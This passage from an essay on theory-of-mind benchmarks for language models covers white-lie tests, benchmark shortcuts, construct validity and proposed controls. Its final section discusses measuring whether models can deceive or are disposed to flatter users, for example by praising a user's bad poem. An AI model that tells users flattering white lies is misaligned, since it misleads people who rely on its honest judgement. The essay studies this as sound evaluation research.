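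Asking models to think step by step helped only a little. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, although the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake. Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question worked much better, raising GPT-4o's score on behaviour from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0 to 96.9.

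However, SimpleToM also allows a shortcut. The main character in every story is unaware of the hidden fact, so the right answer to the first question is always "no". A model inclined to say "no" would do well without considering what anybody could see. That may be how Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 92 per cent on that question and only 22 per cent on behaviour. Similarly, the right answer to the third question is always that the action was reasonable. A model might get it wrong because it misread the question as whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. Adding stories in which Mary has seen the mould would help separate these explanations.

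The scores on behaviour are harder to explain away, especially since the reminder raised them so much. They also fit Ackerman's finding that models could report a teammate's belief almost perfectly but often failed to act on it. That study included both true and false beliefs, so giving the same answer every time would not have worked.

### Training on the tests

If models can pass a test by learning its patterns, training them on similar questions should raise their scores even if their reasoning doesn't improve. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

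Some of their training questions came from ExploreToM, which Sclar and colleagues published in 2024. Its program searches possible sequences of events, such as moving an object or leaving a room, for those that tend to make a chosen model answer incorrectly. A language model can then rewrite the events as a more natural story. Some characters secretly watch an event, so tracking who was in the room is not enough to work out who knows about it.

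Even a benchmark designed to be difficult can allow shortcuts. According to Lu and colleagues, the right answer is "yes" for 22 per cent of ExploreToM's questions and "no" for only 4 per cent. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore get about 85 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right. Lu and colleagues left these questions out of training because including them made it harder for models to learn sound reasoning.

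The rest of the training used stories in which five people move an object around and leave the room one by one. The researchers trained the models on questions about beliefs up to the third order, then tested them on fourth-order questions, such as where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks a tangerine is.

They trained each model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote out some reasoning and received a reward for a correct answer in the right format. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce the correct answers.

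| Size of model | Fourth-order score before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24% | 86% | 88% |
| 1.5 billion | 25% | 89% | 86% |
| 3 billion | 28% | 88% | 93% |
| 7 billion | 29% | 83% | 94% |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 46 per cent. The half-billion-parameter model almost certainly didn't become better than GPT-4o at understanding people. After reinforcement learning, the smallest models often repeated the answer where their reasoning should have been. On a related set of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 41 to 79 per cent while its responses became 88 per cent shorter.

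The rule about what people last learned together may explain much of this. In the tangerine story, all four people in the question were last in the room together when the tangerine was in a blue pantry, which is the correct answer. The rule works the same way for two names or four, so a model that learned something like it from third-order questions would also do well on fourth-order ones.

A version of the 7-billion-parameter model built to handle longer texts seems to have learned more than this. It reached 94.5 per cent after reinforcement learning, and it tracked what each character knew in its written reasoning. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 31 to 77 per cent when Lu and colleagues gave it this reasoning with the final conclusion removed. The 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning raised the score only to 56 per cent. So the same training can give two models similar scores while producing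 useful belief tracking in one and little visible reasoning in the other.

A model that gives short answers may still be tracking beliefs internally, just as people can answer such questions without reciting each step. Stronger evidence of a shortcut comes from changing the stories' style. After reinforcement learning, the smallest model scored 93 per cent on ExploreToM's plain lists of events but 73 per cent on the versions rewritten as natural stories. GPT-4o, without this training, fell only from 67 to 62 per cent. Some of the small model's gain therefore seems to have depended on the format, although it still did better than GPT-4o on the rewritten stories. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) also examined models trained by reinforcement learning and reached the conclusion in its title.

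### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Researchers can agree on all these results and still disagree about whether a model has theory of mind. Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from the question having two meanings. It can mean whether a model infers the same mental states as a person from observed actions, or whether it infers them by the same process. Studies that credit models with theory of mind mostly test whether the answers match, while studies that alter familiar stories test for signs that the process differs from a person's.

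To show why the distinction matters, Hu and colleagues imagine a robot taking the mirror test. In this test, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and touching its own forehead is supposed to show that it recognises its reflection. An engineer could program the robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising anything, but this wouldn't make the test useless for children, because they aren't programmed that way.

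This is also Ullman's answer to Kosinski's dilemma that either models that pass these tests have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. A test can be valid for people but not for models, because we have other reasons to think that children don't pass by absorbing huge amounts of text. We similarly treat "have a nice day" differently when it comes from a person than when it comes from a recording triggered by a motion detector.

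The argument refutes the claim that a good score must mean the same thing for a model as for a child. But requiring a model to use the human process would be too strict, at least for now, because psychologists don't agree on what that process is. Hu and colleagues mention theories that people reason backwards from actions to their likely causes, imagine themselves making the other person's decision, or read mental states more directly from visible cues. As Street and colleagues allow, a model could also have its own reliable method, which would not be a shortcut like those in the table.

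A related criticism is that stories test whether a model can describe other minds, not whether it can adapt to them. Sohail and colleagues point out that someone answering questions about a story is an outside observer, whereas a player in a game has to respond to an opponent who is also responding to them. They cite Lu and colleagues' results as a reason to think a model could solve the stories without simulating anyone's mental states. Partly for this reason, they used games, in which GPT-5 did well.

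For white lies, however, the original claim is mostly about describing. Someone who explains why Helen praised the encyclopedias has understood her lie, even if they would handle a disappointed child badly. Happé's most able participants explained most of the stories but still had social difficulties in everyday life. Failing to adapt to other people is therefore weak evidence that a person or model can't understand a story about them.

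### When a wrong answer is a reasonable one

Critics of the altered stories reply that a model can fail them for reasons other than a lack of theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, examined why models fail when the mislabelled container is transparent. They added one piece of information at a time to 14 stories and gave each version to GPT-4 20 times. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam".

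| What the story adds | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| Only that the container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

The last version differs from the one about recognising the label by only a few words, so the extra length can't explain the improvement. Pi and colleagues also swapped the contents and the label, which rules out a simple association between an object and its container as the explanation. They conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Once told this, it could usually work out what that person wanted.

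This makes GPT-4's failure more specific, but the failure still counts to some extent against its theory of mind. Knowing that people learn from what they see is a basic part of theory of mind, and the version GPT-4 passed comes close to stating what the character knows. GPT-3.5 reached only 54 per cent even with that help. So the experiment is good evidence against pure pattern matching in GPT-4, but weaker evidence that it understood other people soundly.

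Wording can also mislead a careful reader. Hu and colleagues point out that people usually mention things because they matter, so a story that dwells on a false label gives the reader reason to expect a false belief. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive is "confusingly" labelled, and a computer engineer reads the label after her boss has told her to ignore it. In Ullman's story about the telephone call, Mark tells John that he will move the cat and John believes him, but readers are later told that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could reasonably take this to mean that John doesn't know where the cat is, despite the call.

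According to Hu and colleagues, James Strachan and others found in 2024 that people also did worse on altered stories than on the originals, although models did worse still. People use shortcuts too. Most adults recall that 3 × 7 is 21 without calculating it, which doesn't mean they can't multiply. A correct answer reached by a shortcut doesn't show whether a person or a model has the ability, but for most adults we can find out by asking a harder question.

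The reply works best where a story leaves out a relevant fact, such as whether John has looked around yet, or has misleading wording. It doesn't work for Natalie, who was in the room when Michal moved the ring, or for Sam, who filled the bag and wrote the false label herself, because no reasonable reading makes either of them mistaken.

White-lie tests contain both kinds of case. The answer that Jamey really has to work is a reasonable interpretation of the conversation. But if Helen knows that her parents overheard her complaining, the answer that she wanted them to think she was pleased fits only the familiar version of the story.

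## What a test score can and cannot establish

If understanding a white lie requires the ability to attribute second-order beliefs, a model that understands white lies must have that ability. Passing a white-lie test would therefore be evidence of it. Failing wouldn't show that the model lacks it, because a model could attribute second-order beliefs and still not understand white lies, just as many people who can't drive see perfectly well.

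### What a failure tells us

Liu and colleagues cite the second-order requirement and write that the models' low combined scores on Happé's two questions encourage "further investigation into the second-order ToM reasoning capabilities" of current models. This conclusion is cautious, but the requirement gives it little support. If understanding white lies requires second-order ability, a high score would have been evidence of that ability, but a model could have the ability and still score low.

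A failure can still be weak evidence. If everyone who understands white lies has second-order ability, setting those people aside leaves a group in which the ability is less common. Writing S for having the ability and W for understanding white lies,

P(S | not W) = (P(S) − P(W)) / (1 − P(W)).

This effect can be small. For the story about Frank's dirty dishes, 21 of the 38 young people (55 per cent) passed the second-order questions. Excluding the four who could tell lies from jokes lowers this only to 17 of 34 (50 per cent).

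The drop is small because most people who had the ability failed anyway. A failure is strong evidence that the ability is missing only when people or models that have it rarely fail, and TactfulToM gives them several ways to fail. They may believe Jamey's excuse, answer in a form that the scoring program can't read, or follow everyone's beliefs but miss the feelings involved. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) points out that false-belief tests cover only one part of theory of mind, leaving out the understanding of feelings and sensitivity to social context. White-lie stories draw on those too, so a model can fail one for reasons unrelated to nested beliefs.

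A model may attribute the right mental state but not use it. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about whether Mary knew of the mould, the model's score for judging whether she had acted reasonably rose from 25 to 84 per cent.

TactfulToM also contains more direct evidence, because it asks about second-order beliefs separately. If the models did badly on white lies because they lacked second-order reasoning, we would expect the two scores to fall together as the truth became less explicit:

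| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, was the remark true? | 79% | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, second-order beliefs | 69% | 74% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3, was the remark true? | 79% | 52% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, second-order beliefs | 63% | 70% | 56% |

DeepSeek-V3 did best on second-order beliefs at Level 2, where its score for recognising the lie had already fallen by 27 points. Shortcuts may have inflated the belief scores, but nothing in these results suggests that failing at second-order reasoning caused the fall in lie recognition.

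Liu and colleagues also explain successes and failures by different standards. They hold that if word associations or other surface patterns can account for a correct answer, researchers should prefer that explanation to mental-state reasoning. So they attribute the models' success on stories like the one about Santa to common-sense knowledge. The rule is sensible, but wrong answers can have simple explanations too, such as treating Jamey's excuse as true.

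### Whether the requirement carries over to models

Passing a white-lie test shows that a language model has second-order theory of mind only if a model must understand the lie to pass, and must attribute second-order mental states to understand it. The case for the second condition depends on how we interpret the claim that understanding a white lie requires second-order theory of mind.

On the conceptual reading, second-order attribution is part of what "understanding" means, so the requirement applies to language models automatically. But this definition also makes a correct answer weaker evidence of understanding. If understanding Helen's lie includes considering what she thinks her parents know, the answer "She doesn't want to upset them" isn't enough to show that a model understands it. If we count that answer as enough, a model can understand the lie without second-order belief attribution,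 and the requirement is false. So someone who defends the requirement using the demanding sense of "understanding" can't use an easier sense to score the test.

If second-order reasoning is a developmental prerequisite for understanding white lies, that requirement may not apply to language models. Children may need second-order reasoning first because of the order in which memory, language and social experience develop, but a language model's training text mixes explanations of white lies with stories about nested beliefs.

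Some evidence suggests that the same test can measure different things in people and models. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 openly available models short passages in which one character moves another's belongings while the owner is either present or absent. The best models chose the right location 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 83 per cent for people. Whether the owner had been present affected people's answers much more than any model's.

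People and most models were more likely to choose the object's old location when the final sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". This effect was about as strong in people as in a typical model. People and models therefore responded similarly to the verb but not to what John had been able to see. These were first-order tests of fairly small models, so they don't settle anything about white lies, but they show why we can't assume that similar scores have similar causes.

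Researchers could test the developmental reading on models directly by looking for ones that explain white lies well but fail sound second-order tests. A correlation between the two wouldn't be enough, because larger models could do better on both tests even if the tests were unrelated, just as older children do better on most things. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size affects so many scores that an apparent shared ability may mostly reflect size. In Trott and colleagues' study, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points.

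### How much a pass should count

How much a pass should raise our confidence depends on how often a model without second-order reasoning would pass too. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a model uses second-order reasoning or a shortcut. Suppose also that a second-order reasoner passes a white-lie test with probability 0.9 and a shortcut user with probability 0.6. After a pass, the probability of second-order reasoning is

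(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The pass has raised it by only ten percentage points, because shortcut users often pass as well.

Now add a control that a second-order reasoner passes with probability 0.8 and a shortcut user with probability 0.1. It is easiest to work with odds, which we multiply by the ratio of the two pass rates each time:

| Result | Odds of second-order reasoning | Probability |
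|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Passes the white-lie test | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |
| Passes the test and the control | 12 to 1 | 0.92 |
| Passes the test but fails the control | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |

The control is much more informative, even though second-order reasoners find it harder, because the ratio between the pass rates is 8 for the control and 1.5 for the original test.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two results are independent once we know which kind of reasoner the model is. Among shortcut users, for example, those that pass the original test must be no more likely than the rest to pass the control. This assumption can fail badly when items resemble each other. Ten independent passes at 0.9 and 0.6 would give odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and a probability of 0.98. But if the ten stories share a template, so that a model gets either all or none of them right,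 ten passes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.6. TactfulToM's seven questions about emotional soothing showed this pattern.

The control also loses its value if models have trained on it. If training raised the shortcut user's pass rate from 0.1 to 0.8, passing the control would provide no further evidence.

The conclusion also depends on how likely second-order reasoning seemed before the test. Someone who gives a model a 10 per cent chance of using it should raise that to 57 per cent after the model passes both tests. For a ten-year-old, we might reasonably start at 90 per cent and reach 93 after the white-lie test alone. The same score can therefore justify different conclusions about a child and a model, even if both were equally likely to pass by a shortcut.

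### Four versions of Helen's story

A better control needs good construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers want to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the whole dispute over models' theory-of-mind scores as a problem of construct validity, which psychologists faced long before anyone tested a language model. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) examined the classic tests and concluded that most don't require test-takers to represent another person's mental state.

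*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* applies two criteria to theory-of-mind tests. A test must require people to represent what someone else has in mind, and to do so even when that mental state conflicts with reality or with another person's view. The paper finds that the Strange Stories and false-belief tasks meet both criteria.

Neither criterion covers the order of belief, however. In Happé's original story, Helen's parents don't know that she is disappointed, and she correctly believes that they don't. A reader who considers only what the parents know will therefore also be right about what Helen thinks they know. Just as a first-order test needs a character who is wrong about the world, a second-order test needs one who is wrong about someone else's mind.

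The study of children proposed earlier included one such story, in which Helen's parents have overheard her complaining without her realising it. A complete design also needs the reverse, in which she wrongly thinks they overheard. All four versions could share this text:

*Helen has wanted a rabbit all year. She opens her present upstairs, finds a set of encyclopedias and tells her brother how disappointed she is. [One of the four endings below goes here.] At tea, her parents ask how she likes her present. "It's lovely, thank you," she says. "It's just what I wanted."*

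The main question is "Does Helen expect her parents to believe her?" The last four columns give the answers that different strategies predict.

| Version | What goes in the brackets | Second-order reasoning | Parents' knowledge only | Manners only | "No" if anyone may have overheard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody listening | Her parents are in the garden, where Helen can see them. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
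| Unnoticed listeners | Her parents are outside the door and hear her. Helen thinks they are in the garden. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| False alarm | Her parents are in the garden and hear nothing. Helen hears a creak and is sure they are outside the door and heard her. | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noticed listeners | Her parents are outside the door and hear her. Helen sees them there. | No | No | Yes | No |

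Comparing "nobody listening" with "noticed listeners" doesn't help much, because what the parents know changes along with what Helen thinks they know. A reader who considers only the parents' knowledge therefore gives the same answers as one who considers Helen's beliefs about it. The comparison can identify only a reader who relies on manners.

To separate first-order from second-order reasoning, a test has to change one fact at a time. Only the parents' knowledge changes between "nobody listening" and "unnoticed listeners", so a first-order reasoner switches from "yes" to "no" while a second-order reasoner keeps answering "yes". Only Helen's belief changes between "nobody listening" and "false alarm", so the second-order reasoner switches and the first-order reasoner doesn't. The other two pairs that differ in one fact, "unnoticed listeners" with "noticed listeners" and "false alarm" with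 "noticed listeners", work the same way.

A model should get credit only if it answers all four versions correctly. If answers were scored separately, a model that relied on manners would score 50 per cent, as would one that considered only the parents' knowledge. A model that answered "no" whenever anyone might have overheard would score 75 per cent. None of these strategies gets all four right. A model that guessed would do so about 6 per cent of the time (one in 16). A second-order reasoner that made independent errors on one question in 20 would do so 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). These rates are close to those of the control in the calculation above.

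A model could still answer correctly by considering only whether Helen thinks she was overheard, and assuming that people don't expect to fool anyone who has heard the truth from them. This shortcut requires attributing to Helen a belief about an event, not a belief about what her parents know. The story about Frank's dishes had the same weakness.

A fifth version can detect it. Helen sees her parents at the door and knows that they heard her say "those boring old books", but she is sure they think she meant her schoolbooks. She still expects them to believe her, so the right answer is "yes".

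The stories also need testing on people. In "noticed listeners", some readers may think Helen hopes to persuade her parents that she has changed her mind. If many give that explanation, the story is ambiguous and needs rewriting, and a model shouldn't lose marks for giving the same one.

### Further questions, fair scoring and human results

Happé's comprehension question, "Was it true?", has the same answer in every version of this item, so it can only check whether a model has followed the story. Other questions help explain why a model went wrong:

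| Question | Nobody listening | Unnoticed listeners | False alarm | Noticed listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was what Helen said true? | No | No | No | No |
| Do her parents know she is disappointed? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does Helen think they know? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does Helen expect them to believe her? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A model that gets only the last question wrong can attribute the second-order belief but doesn't use it. One that also gets the second question wrong has probably lost track of who heard what. Each question should go in a separate prompt, because Gu and colleagues' results suggest that answering one question can help a model answer the next.

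The models should also explain Helen's remark in their own words. People who don't know which model wrote an explanation should grade at least a sample, and any automatic grader's grades should have to agree with theirs. A good explanation of "false alarm" would mention that Helen thinks her parents already know. "She was being polite" may be true but doesn't show that the model tracked this belief.

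One story isn't enough, however well designed. Researchers would need dozens with different plots, not all involving presents or eavesdropping, and should keep some unpublished so that companies can't train models on them. Balancing the wording would also help, as Trott and colleagues did by mentioning each location in their stories exactly twice and varying which came first and last.

People should take the same test as the model under the same conditions, with one question at a time. Hu and colleagues advise against assuming that people would get everything right. The adults in Trott and colleagues' study were wrong about one time in six on simple first-order passages, so a model that scores 85 per cent on a harder test may not be doing badly.

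Few AI researchers take all these precautions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53 per cent came with some evidence of construct validity. Only 32 per cent included a comparison with people, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues did better than most by testing people at all, though they tested only 12.

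Reports should include the results for each item and version as well as the overall score. A model that always answers "yes" and one that answers based only on what the parents know both get half the answers right, but they make different mistakes. Publishing the individual answers would let other researchers see the difference and check whether a few badly written stories account for most of the errors.

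It would also be useful to know whether models that pass this item do well on other second-order tests, and whether this holds among models of similar size. Psychologists look for such agreement between human tests and don't always find it. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, report an average correlation of only 0.089 between the Strange Stories and a test in which people identify mental states from photographs of eyes. They take such results as a reason to doubt the tests. But by Quesque and Rossetti's criteria, the eyes test doesn't measure theory of mind, so a weak correlation with it is weak evidence against the Strange Stories. Agreement with other tests that require nested beliefs would be more informative.

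### Understanding a lie, telling one and being disposed to lie

Even the best version of Helen's story would test only whether a model understands someone else's lie. It wouldn't show whether the model can tell a convincing lie itself, or whether it tends to lie to its users. Researchers studying deception need to measure these separately.

A model that scores low on a white-lie test may still be able to deceive people. Telling a lie requires one fewer level of attribution than understanding someone else's, so a model might mislead a user and still be unable to explain Helen's remark.

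A high score also doesn't show that a model would be a skilled liar. *Position*, a 2024 paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks, distinguishes predicting what others will do from adapting to them. In its experiments, many openly available models predicted well but struggled to adapt, even to partners who behaved in very simple ways. A liar has to adapt when the listener becomes suspicious or asks a follow-up question. Researchers can measure this ability by telling a model to keep a surprise party secret and having someone question it. They should count refusals separately from unconvincing lies, because a model that refuses may still be able to lie.

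A test of whether a model is disposed to lie should not instruct it to lie. For example, researchers could show a model a bad poem, say that a stranger wrote it, and ask for its opinion. In a separate conversation, a nervous user could present the same poem as their own. If the model reliably calls the poem poor in the first case and wonderful in the second, it may be telling a white lie. The researchers would need to repeat both conversations many times, since a model's opinions can vary by chance.

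Researchers could then have the user ask for blunt criticism of the poem. If the model still praises it, the model may be flattering users by default instead of responding to what this one wants. If the model stops praising it, that still wouldn't show second-order reasoning, because a model could learn from examples when people welcome praise.

Liu and colleagues ask whether models should understand white lies only to interpret people, or should also be able to tell them. A developer might well want a model that understands white lies but isn't inclined to tell them. Such an assistant could recognise that Helen was being kind to her parents and still give its own users an honest opinion of their poems.
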